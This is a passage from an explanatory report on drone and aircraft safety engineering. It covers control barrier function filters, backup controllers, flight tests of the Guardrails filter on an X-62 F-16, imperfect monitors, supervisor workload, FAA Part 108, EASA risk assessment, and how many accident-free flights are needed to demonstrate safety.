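The multi-aircraft version that Vielmetti and colleagues published in November 2025 adds a new backup, along with the shared trajectories and planning slots described in the section on planners. One aircraft, the leader, follows a path that a computer has checked before the flight. The others fly beside it in formation, and their backup is to join the leader's path and follow it in single file.

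The aircraft need enough space between them on that path. Two aircraft ten metres apart along a tight bend may be only six metres apart in a straight line. The researchers therefore add a margin ε, which depends on how sharply the path curves, to the minimum separation δ. An aircraft may commit to joining the path only if it will be at least δ + ε from the others when it gets there. Every aircraft must also have a safe committed trajectory at the start. If any aircraft can't find one, the method doesn't work for that formation.

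In the simulations, a leader and two followers crossed a cube of space 100 metres wide containing 25 randomly placed cylinders. The researchers compared three methods on the same 100 layouts.

| Method | Trials without a collision | Average distance from assigned position |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Agent gatekeeper | 100% | 6.32 m |
| Model predictive control | 68% | 4.32 m |
| Control barrier function filter | 22% | 7.48 m |

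Model predictive control kept the formation better because it left less often, even when leaving would have been safer. The filter did so poorly partly because the simulated aircraft flew like small aeroplanes and could slow down by only 20%, so they could not stop in front of an obstacle. When the two comparison methods found no permitted command, the researchers let them break the minimum separation, with a large penalty for doing so. This is a reasonable fallback, but it gives up the guarantee when the aircraft most need it.

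The researchers also flew three palm-sized quadcopters through a narrow gate five times. Each time, the followers left the formation, passed through the gate behind the leader and returned to their positions without a collision. A computer had calculated the paths in advance, and a motion-capture system tracked the aircraft's positions. The flights show that real quadcopters can follow such paths, but not that they can run the algorithm on board. With only five flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

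### Control barrier functions

Gatekeeper accepts or rejects whole plans, while a *safety filter* works on individual commands. The most common type uses a *control barrier function*, a function h(x) of the drone's state x that is positive when the drone is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a wall at distance d and a clearance of 1.5 metres, the simplest choice is h = d − 1.5, which is also the robustness value from the section on written rules. The *safe set* is all states with h(x) ≥ 0.

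To keep the drone in this set, the filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x),

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the wall, h is large and may fall quickly. At the limit, h is zero and may not fall at all. A drone that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition can't leave it.

At each step, the filter looks for the command u that is closest to the planner's command u_p and meets the condition:

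minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x).

If the planner's command already meets the safety condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. For most vehicle models, the filter's calculation is an optimisation problem that a small computer can solve many times a second.

In one dimension, no optimisation is necessary. If the drone approaches the wall at speed v, the distance falls by v metres each second, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes

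v ≤ α(d − 1.5).

With α = 0.5 per second, the filter limits the drone to 12 metres a second at 25.5 metres from the wall, 6 at 13.5 metres, and 1 at 3.5 metres. At 13.5 metres, it leaves a planner's command of 5 metres a second unchanged but reduces a command of 8 to 6.

In two dimensions, the filter restricts only the movement towards the wall. Suppose the planner commands 8 metres a second towards the wall and 6 along it, and the limit on the approach is 4. The filter reduces the 8 to 4 and leaves the 6 unchanged, so the drone gradually turns to fly beside the wall. But if the planner keeps commanding the drone straight at the poplar, the filter slows the drone almost to a stop, and the drone stays there until the planner finds another way or the battery runs low.

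### A filter that respects the brakes

The one-dimensional filter can require harder braking than the drone is capable of. A drone that follows the limit exactly has to slow down at a rate of α·v. At 12 metres a second with α = 0.5, this is 6 m/s², but the drone can brake at only 4 m/s². It would exceed the limit immediately, and the proof would no longer apply.

With α = ⅓, the required braking stays within 4 m/s². But the filter starts to slow the drone 37.5 metres from the wall, and the drone takes about 9.5 seconds to get within three metres of it. Ordinary braking from the same speed takes three seconds.

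A better function includes the braking distance:

h = d − 1.5 − v²/(2a),

where a is the greatest possible braking rate. The command u is now an acceleration, and the condition becomes

u ≤ a·(α·h/v − 1).

For a = 4 m/s², v = 12 metres a second and α = 1 per second, this gives the following limits.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 43.5 m | 24 m | 4 m/s² |
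| 31.5 m | 12 m | 0 |
| 25.5 m | 6 m | −2 m/s² |
| 19.5 m | 0 | −4 m/s² |

The filter first prevents the drone from accelerating, then brakes gently, and never brakes harder than 4 m/s² as long as h is not negative. The table leaves out the half-second delay. Subtracting v × 0.5 in the formula for h to account for it moves the point where h reaches zero from 19.5 to 25.5 metres, which is also where the Simplex monitor would switch.

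Such a function is easy to find for one wall and one braking rate, but usually nobody can write one down for an aircraft with eight or ten variables and limited control surfaces.

### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary and colleagues avoid this problem by building the function around a backup manoeuvre. Several times a second, software of this kind simulates the next T seconds as if the backup took over now. Their function is the smallest safety margin during the simulation, or the margin at its end if that is smaller. If the value is positive, the aircraft can still escape.

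They also replace the optimisation with a blend of two commands:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh),

where β sets how early the backup starts to have an effect. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. In between, the aircraft follows a mixture. With λ = 0.5, a pilot's command to roll left at 20 degrees a second and a backup command to roll right at 30 produce a roll to the right at 5.

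The team tested this system, called Guardrails, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024, using the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The team published the results in March 2026. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The limits were a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet, a geofence, and a load of between 0.2 and 4 g on the pilot. Some tests combined all of these types of limit.

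A human pilot flew the aircraft in every test and deliberately tried to break the limits. An AI pilot can also fly the X-62, but the team didn't test the filter with it. The flights are therefore strong evidence that the filter can restrain a human pilot on a full-sized aircraft, but weaker evidence that it can restrain a learned planner. A learned planner may keep sending commands that would break a limit for much longer than a person would, or change its commands several times faster.

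Guardrails passed all 14 test points over five flights. In one geofence test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden area, but the aircraft kept flying along its edge. In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always had some control. The measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, but the researchers still counted these tests as passed. Their model treats the response to a load command as a simple lag, while the real aircraft overshoots. They could have added a margin or used a more detailed model.

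Near the floor, the aircraft also bounced gently up and down. As the pilot pushed down, the backup gained influence and lifted the aircraft, then lost influence as the aircraft moved away from the limit. A steeper blend would reduce the bouncing but take more control from the pilot. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Guardrails did not cover that hazard, because a filter enforces only the limits its designers set. The researchers suggest adding limits on pitch angle and angle of attack.

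If the tests were independent, 14 successes in 14 tests would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%. The lead author also heads 3Laws, a company he co-founded to turn such safety technology into products, so tests by an outside group would be useful.

Before the F-16 flights, the team used the same kind of filter on a quadrotor. In an outdoor test, a person flew it towards a virtual wall at more than 100 kilometres an hour, and the filter stopped it before it crossed. The filter's backup manoeuvre was to slow the quadrotor to a hover inside the permitted area. A drone braking at 4 m/s² would need at least 96 metres to stop from that speed, so a fast aircraft with such a filter must either brake hard or start slowing down early.

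### Switching or filtering

| | Switch to a backup | Filter the commands |
|---|---|---|
| Abruptness | The drone goes from full speed to full braking at once | The correction grows as the drone approaches the limit |
| What engineers have to prove | The backup, the monitor and the switch work | A permitted command exists in every state of the safe set |
| Conflicting limits | One manoeuvre has to be safe for all of them | The limits may leave no permitted command |
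| Limited thrust | The switching point has to allow for it | The function h has to include it |
| Return of control | Needs a separate rule | Happens automatically |

Abrupt braking is mostly a nuisance for the delivery drone, although it may swing a parcel hanging on a line. A pilot or passenger would mind it more.

Backup controllers and safety filters differ more in how hard they are to verify. An engineer can test a brake-and-hover backup in a few hundred flights and understand its code in an afternoon. To trust a filter, the engineer has to prove mathematically that it always leaves at least one permitted command, whatever state the drone is in.

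Two hazards are enough to cause such a conflict. Suppose a drone is flying between a wall on its left and a second drone closing in from the right. The limit for the second drone requires the first to move left at 2 metres a second or more, but the limit for the wall allows at most 1, so no command satisfies both. A designer can let the filter break the less important limit, as planners do when their margins leave no room.

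Guardrails combines its limits by taking the smallest margin and uses the same backup manoeuvre for all of them. A level turn keeps the aircraft away from a geofence without changing its height, so it works for both the geofence and the height limit. It may not avoid another aircraft, and Singletary and colleagues write that collision avoidance would need a different, evasive backup.

Returning control to the planner is harder with a switch. Suppose the monitor switches at 25.5 metres, but the brakes respond after 0.1 seconds instead of the 0.5 that the designers allowed for. After 0.6 seconds of braking, the drone has slowed to 9.6 metres a second and is 17.8 metres from the wall, which is also the switching distance for that speed. A moment later, the drone is farther away than the switching distance, and a simple monitor would give control back to the planner. If the planner accelerates,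 the monitor switches again, and the drone approaches the wall in a series of lurches.

Repeatedly switching control between the planner and the backup can be dangerous. Chambers and colleagues saw this switching when a drone returned to Offboard mode during a landing. To prevent it, designers can require a larger margin for giving control back than for taking it away, a minimum waiting time, or a new plan that passes the check. ASTM allows the monitor to return control once the complex function behaves acceptably again, while Gatekeeper returns control only when a new candidate plan passes its check.

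The two approaches also work together. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a filter could correct single bad commands, while a backup controller takes over when the planner's assumptions no longer hold. For example, a drone could filter a command that would bring it slightly too close to a tree, and switch to its backup if its camera stops delivering usable images.

### Where the guarantee ends

Every proof in this section depends on an accurate state estimate, a correct vehicle model, a suitable backup and a fast enough monitor. The next table shows the effect of changing one of these conditions at a time in the earlier example, where a drone flying at 12 metres a second should switch to its backup 25.5 metres from a wall.

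| What is wrong | Speed at which the drone hits the wall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It stops 1.5 metres away |
| The distance reading is 1 metre too high | It stops 0.5 metres away |
| The distance reading is 3 metres too high | 3.5 m/s |
| The drone brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 5.2 m/s |
| The monitor reacts half a second late | 6 m/s |
| The wall is missing from the obstacle list | 12 m/s |

The clearance is enough to cover the small error in the second row but not the larger ones. With a weaker brake or a late monitor, the drone still collides, but more slowly than it would with no backup. A missing wall removes the protection completely, whether the drone uses a switch or a filter.

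Zheng and colleagues describe this as formally correct reasoning from a wrong model of the world. According to Al-Eryani, every published version of the guarantee he knows of assumes either that the monitor reads the true state or that its errors are random with a known rate. The 66-metre height error at Pendleton, which followed a software update, fits neither assumption.

An error in the vehicle model is easier to find, because engineers can measure how hard a drone brakes. They should measure this with the heaviest parcel, a tailwind and a nearly empty battery.

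A verified backup can still be wrong for the situation. Hovering, returning and landing each have dangers, as the section on failsafes explained. In most proofs, a drone counts as safe once it hovers at a distance from all known obstacles, usually regardless of how long its battery will last. At the Melbourne light show, a backup that had passed every test within the published wind limit might still not have held its position.

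### Limiting the risk with an imperfect monitor

Since monitors make mistakes, a more modest guarantee states how probable an accident remains. Let p be the probability that a flight becomes dangerous, m the probability that the monitor misses the danger, f the probability of a false alarm on a safe flight, and b the probability that the backup itself causes an accident when it takes over. The risk per flight is then

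p·(m + (1 − m)·b) + (1 − p)·f·b.

With the invented rates from the previous section, one flight in 10,000 becomes dangerous, and the monitor misses 10% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. If one backup manoeuvre in 1,000 ends in an accident, the first part of the formula gives about one accident per 100,000 flights, nearly all from missed dangers. The second part adds about one more, from unnecessary takeovers. The total is about two accidents per 100,000 flights, compared with ten if the drone had no backup and every dangerous flight ended in an accident.

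The backup stops being worthwhile when the total reaches ten, which happens at about one accident in 110 manoeuvres, the rate worked out in the previous section.

Researchers have derived more careful versions. As Al-Eryani summarises it, a 2026 paper by Kaczmarek treats the monitor as a sensor with measured rates of missed and false alarms and spread of reaction times, and derives a limit on the risk of failure over a fixed period. Unlike the formula above, this calculation includes delays.

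*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) deals with faults in perception. It combines model predictive control with a fallback that the system can always carry out, and a monitor whose miss rate has a proven limit. If the monitor doesn't miss the fault, the system stays within its limits with certainty. Overall, the probability of staying within them is at least

1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − D.

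Here δ is the designer's target miss rate, and N is the number of examples used to calibrate the monitor. D measures how much the faults in the real flight differ from those in the examples. It is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. With δ = 5%, N = 99 and D = 2%, the guarantee is at least 92%.

The designer controls the first two terms but not D, which nobody can measure until the unfamiliar faults have occurred. If the drone meets a type of fault that the examples don't contain, D can approach 1 and the guarantee becomes worthless. The limit also covers only a single period of operation. The 8% risk per flight applies only when a fault occurs, but an operator with 6,000 flights a day would still need a far lower one.

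A designer can also check the monitor against a model of the system before the drone flies. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) starts from a probabilistic model of how the system moves between states and what its sensors report in each. The method uses this model to calculate the risk given each possible sequence of readings up to a set length. The monitor misses an alarm if the risk is above a threshold and it raises no alarm. The method can therefore show that a learned monitor misses no alarms on sequences up to that length, provided that the model is right.

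*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines a *cautious* monitor as one whose risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same sensor readings. A cautious monitor misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong, because it estimates risk from the readings without knowing the true state.

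## Remote supervision and the evidence needed for approval

Operators of autonomous drones usually keep a person on the ground who watches the flights and can order a drone to hold, return or land. Regulators rely partly on this person and partly on evidence that the drone rarely needs intervention.

### What a supervisor can still catch

In an invented example, a monitor detects a hazard immediately and its alarm takes 0.5 seconds to reach the ground. The supervisor needs two seconds to notice the alarm, six to understand it and one to choose a command, which takes another 0.5 seconds to reach the drone. The total is ten seconds, in which a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres. A faster radio link could save at most one of those seconds. Link delay matters more to a pilot who steers by hand, because each movement of the sticks responds to a position half a second old and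 takes effect half a second later, when the drone is 15 metres past that position.

No supervisor could have prevented the Pendleton crashes after the motors stopped, since the drones hit the ground within about four seconds. A warning before the shutdown might not have helped either, because ground stations normally display the drone's own estimates, and a height of zero looks correct at the end of a landing.

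A remote supervisor is better suited to handling hazards that develop over minutes. At Tolleson, the second drone left more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. Keeping it on the ground would have delayed one parcel, and a supervisor could have made that decision without knowing about the crane. A supervisor can also notice an approaching storm, two drones waiting for each other, or a crowd gathering at a landing place.

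The supervisor's command passes through the drone's software, which may be the source of the problem. In the tests by Chambers and colleagues, the software sometimes ignored a pilot who took control. Supervisors also need to know what their screens can show. The pilot of the Melbourne light show didn't know that the ground computer displayed the wind speed.

### Several drones per person

According to FLYING, Amazon's MK30 serves customers within about 7.5 miles and cruises at up to 73 miles an hour, so the longest round trip takes little more than 12 minutes, plus hovering time. If each flight lasts 15 minutes and Amazon spreads its 6,000 daily deliveries over 12 hours, about 125 drones are in the air at any time, and assigning a supervisor to each would defeat much of the purpose of automation.

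Suppose each drone needs help once every two hours, for three minutes on average. It then takes up 2.5% of a supervisor's time. If the requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

W = s·ρ/(1 − ρ),

where s is the average handling time and ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy.

| Drones per supervisor | Share of time busy | Average wait before the supervisor responds |
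|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 20 seconds |
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 28 | 70% | 7 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 27 minutes |

Even with four drones, one request in ten arrives while the supervisor is busy with another. A drone that has only seconds to respond to a hazard therefore has to act by itself and let the supervisor review its response afterwards. The formula also assumes that the drones' problems are unrelated, but a gust front or radio interference can affect many drones at once, as may have happened at the Vivid Sydney show.

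In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested how the number of vehicles affects a supervisor's performance. In their simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles that flew themselves, and redirected them to urgent targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, the participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance drops once a supervisor is busy about 70% of the time.

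Sixteen isn't a general limit, because choosing a new target for a missile is different work from finding a landing place for a drone. The 70% figure probably transfers better, but it concerns overload. A supervisor of reliable delivery drones may instead have too little to do for hours, then get an alarm that is probably false. People who deal with many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding.

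### How developers handle violations

When an autonomous component makes an error or violates a requirement, many developers still leave the response to a person. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked about this in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Notify a human operator | 30% |
| Hand control to the operator | 20% |
| Take an autonomous action | 16% |
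| Respond autonomously and adapt the mission | 14% |
| Treat it like a system failure | 14% |
| Take control away from the operator | 3% |

Only 34 people answered this question, too few to show reliably that notifying an operator is more common than handing over control. They could choose several responses, but the shares add up to about 100%, so they are probably shares of all answers rather than of people. If so, more than 30% of the developers notified an operator. The answers date from April to June 2019. Across the whole survey, 40% of respondents worked in the space industry and only 16% in aviation. Unlike a drone flying towards a tree, a spacecraft in a stable orbit can often wait for instructions.

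On a related question about monitoring, 16% of the answers mentioned checking that a commanded action had produced the intended result. This check would reveal that a drone had not followed a command to land or return.

### Part 108 in the United States

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, would replace individual waivers with general rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. By law, the agency has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, and the White House office that reviews regulations received the text on 10 July. The rule was still not final in early December.

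Pete Meachum, the Department of Transportation's chief of staff, told an industry event that the final rule would closely match what was already public, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The proposal is therefore a reasonable guide to the final rule, although details may change.

The plan in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* would move responsibility from an individual pilot to a company. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate. Pilot Institute, a training company, says coordinators would need five hours of experience with the drone model and would work through a simplified interface. The aircraft would have to stay stable by itself in normal and abnormal conditions. The manufacturer would state in its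 manual how many drones one coordinator may supervise, and the FAA would assess, case by case, plans to fly several drones.

Some of the more than 3,000 public comments criticised this division of work. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that commenters argued that coordinators who can give only high-level commands no longer provide a safety backstop. Operators who rely on skilled pilots also feared that the rule would ground them. The field tests by Chambers and colleagues support the first point, because a pilot had to take manual control to save their drone when it began alternating between modes during a landing. But that pilot was at the test site, and a coordinator watching 20 drones from several kilometres away would probably have reacted too late, whatever controls they had.

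Under the proposal, a manufacturer's declaration would replace the traditional airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer would state that its aircraft meets accepted industry standards, and the FAA would have to approve the declaration, according to FlightGlobal. Those standards will therefore largely determine how far Part 108 covers unsafe decisions.

The proposal deals mainly with one kind of unsafe decision, choosing a path that leads to another aircraft. Drones would have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. They would also have to give way to crewed aircraft that don't broadcast when those aircraft are arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Class B and C), or flying within half a mile of 2,500 or more people. In those densely populated areas, drones would have to detect and avoid non-broadcasting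 aircraft automatically. Over groups of 25 or more people, operators would have to compare flight plans in advance to prevent conflicts.

Cranes and cables don't broadcast, so these rules offer no protection from them. According to the fact sheet, operators would have to identify and mitigate such hazards along the route. One provision could increase drones' exposure to cables by letting them fly within 50 feet (15 metres) of structures such as power lines, with the owner's permission. Crewed aircraft seldom fly there, which lowers the risk of a midair collision, but the drone would depend more on its ability to detect thin wires.

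### The pilots' objection

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) raised the Tolleson crane collisions in its comments on Part 108. In a passage quoted by FLYING, AOPA wrote that the apparent systemic problem "must be examined and addressed".

Amazon had already denied any problem with its technology, but the FAA must answer more fully. DLA Piper notes that the agency has to respond to significant concerns and give its reasons, but may not disclose the changes it is considering while its review continues. Its formal reply should therefore come with the final rule.

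The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026, but only for right-of-way rules and devices that make aircraft electronically visible, not for obstacles. More than half of the original comments had concerned right-of-way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. AOPA is right that obstacles are a gap, because a company could meet every requirement for avoiding aircraft and still send a second drone into a crane. A modest requirement to suspend departures along a route after an unexplained loss of contact would close part of this gap.

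### European risk assessment

European approval starts from the planned operation. Under the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by an international group of aviation authorities, the operator rates the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft. The two ratings together determine a level from SAIL I to SAIL VI, which sets how much evidence the operator needs for each safety objective.

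SORA's central event is loss of control of the operation. Its causes include technical problems, human error, bad conditions and problems with external services such as satellite navigation. In principle, a collision with a crane counts as loss of control whatever the reason. But a planner that chooses a bad path doesn't clearly fit any of these causes, so an assessor could overlook it.

EASA's proposed guidance for SAIL III, the medium-risk level, is narrower because it limits loss of control to technical failures and malfunctions. It still covers some unsafe decisions, because developers have to look for software errors that could directly cause a loss of control. One of its examples is a flight into the ground after the remote pilot receives misleading position data. It is less clear whether the guidance covers the camera that can't resolve a cable at dusk.

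The guidance also explains the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁴ technical losses of control per flight hour. EASA assumes that other causes double this rate to 10⁻³ and that one loss of control in 1,000 kills someone, which gives one death per million flight hours. If a technical failure triggers a parachute, EASA counts this as a loss of control even if the parachute prevents any injury. The operator gets credit for the parachute elsewhere in the assessment.

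At higher risk levels, EASA examines the design itself, and it requires a full type certificate at SAIL V and VI. This makes errors in requirements and code less likely to remain, but everyone involved may still have overlooked a hazard such as a cable.

### Guidance for learned components

In March 2024, EASA published a concept paper on machine learning, which fills part of the gap left by its SAIL III guidance. Under the paper, developers should define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the training data represents them, and monitor the network in use. These steps address unsafe decisions, because a trained network can give a wrong answer even when every chip works. However, the paper covers only systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. A drone that makes its own decisions without a human partner belongs to a higher level of automation, which EASA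 left for later guidance.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began joint work in 2019 on a development process for machine learning in aviation (ARP6983/ED-324). The process covers errors that arise from data and requirements as well as broken parts. The drafts concentrated on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before it enters service. This describes an obstacle detector well but fits a policy trained by reinforcement learning poorly, because such a policy has no fixed set of labelled examples for an assessor to inspect, and its behaviour depends on a reward and a simulator.

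### How many accident-free flights are enough

Service records cover failures and unsafe decisions alike, since an accident counts whatever caused it. If each flight has the same small accident probability p and flights are independent, the probability of no accident in n flights is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If each flight independently has a probability p of an accident, the probability of n flights without one is about e^(−pn). This equals 5% when pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so after n accident-free flights, an operator can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million takes three million accident-free flights, or 500 days at 6,000 flights a day, and longer if there is an accident.

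| Accidents so far | Flights needed to show a rate below one in a million | Days at 6,000 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 500 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 790 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 1,050 |

A very safe drone can fail this test by bad luck. If its true accident rate is one in ten million flights, it still has a 26% chance of at least one accident in three million flights. The result also depends on how the operator defines an accident. The MK30 has crashed in Arizona and Michigan, so its count can't be zero if every crash is included, but it could still be zero if only serious injuries are.

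EASA's limit for technical losses of control is much easier to test. The test requires 3/(5 × 10⁻⁴) = 6,000 flight hours without a loss of control. With 15-minute flights, 6,000 flights a day produce 1,500 hours, so the test takes four days. Testing the limit of one death in a million hours directly would take three million hours, or about five and a half years at that rate. The large difference comes from assuming that only one loss of control in 1,000 is fatal, a fraction that depends on the aircraft's weight and the people below.

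Combining records from several companies doesn't solve the problem. According to FLYING, the drone delivery companies Zipline and Wing had together completed more than two million deliveries by November 2025. Even two million perfect flights would show only that the rate was below 1.5 in a million, and the companies fly different aircraft with different software.

Even one accident per million deliveries may be too many. Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, which would mean 500 accidents a year at that rate.

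### Why a software update weakens the evidence

The calculation assumes that the accident rate, p, stays the same, but a software update can change it. In the strictest view, the count of flights restarts at zero after each update. If a company updates its software every 30 days, it completes 180,000 flights per version. Even if none of those flights has an accident, they show only that the rate is below one in 60,000 flights.

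An update that only changes a label on a screen does not justify discarding all earlier flights as evidence, but counting them all is too lenient after a change to height sensing. As an invented example, suppose that one update in 100 introduces a fault that crashes one flight in 1,000. The average added risk just after an update is then one crash in 100,000 flights, which is ten times the limit that the operator spent 500 days demonstrating. Flights made before the update provide no evidence about the fault.

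Similarly, EASA lets an applicant use service history only after showing that both the design and the operating conditions are closely similar. Flights in the Arizona desert are therefore weak evidence of how a drone will perform in a Michigan winter, even if its software is unchanged. Without relevant history, the applicant must assume that every failure will probably occur during the drone's life.

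Releasing an update gradually limits the damage if it contains a fault. If the fault crashes one flight in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 flights has a 95% chance of revealing it. An operator can make those flights over empty land with a few aircraft. The same trial has only a 3% chance of revealing a fault that crashes one flight in 100,000. Keeping the monitor and backup controller unchanged, as the ASTM design allows, preserves the evidence for those parts, provided the update doesn't alter the data they receive.

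### What simulation and incident reports add

Three million simulated flights are feasible. At the six minutes per flight that Shrinah and Bennett reported, they would take 1,000 computers about 12 days. But ordinary flights are mostly uneventful in a simulator too, so engineers learn more by simulating rare situations often. They can divide the accident rate into parts:

p = Σ P(situation) × P(accident | situation).

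Suppose a drone meets an unmapped crane once in 100,000 flights. If it avoids the crane in all of 3,000 varied simulations, the probability of hitting one is below 0.1% per encounter, at 95% confidence. Unmapped cranes would then cause fewer than one accident per 100 million flights. After an update, the developer can repeat the simulations within hours.

This result depends on how often cranes really appear and how realistic the simulated camera is. Chambers and colleagues reproduced only four of six simulated failures with a real drone. The opposite error, where a real failure doesn't appear in simulation, is more dangerous. The sum also leaves out every situation that nobody thought of.

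Incident reports can reveal some of those situations. Under Part 108, operators would report each drone's flight hours and events such as unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, and damage above $500. The FAA could then calculate event rates per flight hour. Most event reports would be due within ten days, according to Pilot Institute.

Minor incidents also provide statistical evidence sooner. Suppose one cable strike in 20 injures someone. To show that cables injure someone on fewer than one flight in a million, an operator needs to show that strikes occur on fewer than 20 in a million. That takes 150,000 flights without a strike, or 25 days, which fits between monthly updates. However, the operator also needs evidence for the ratio of strikes to injuries, and some accidents, such as a drone cutting its motors at 66 metres, have no minor version that would happen first.

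Incident reports also have to lead to changes. Amazon reported the Waco cable strike in 2025, and a year later another MK30 hit a cable and crashed near Detroit.

It is unclear whether the proposal would require reports of near misses. Pilot Institute includes them among the events to report, but the FAA's fact sheet does not list them. A drone that passes 20 centimetres from a cable and completes its delivery might therefore go unreported. Manufacturers would have to keep flight data for at least two years and could search it for such passes. But if the software never detected the cable, the drone's log will not show that it was there.
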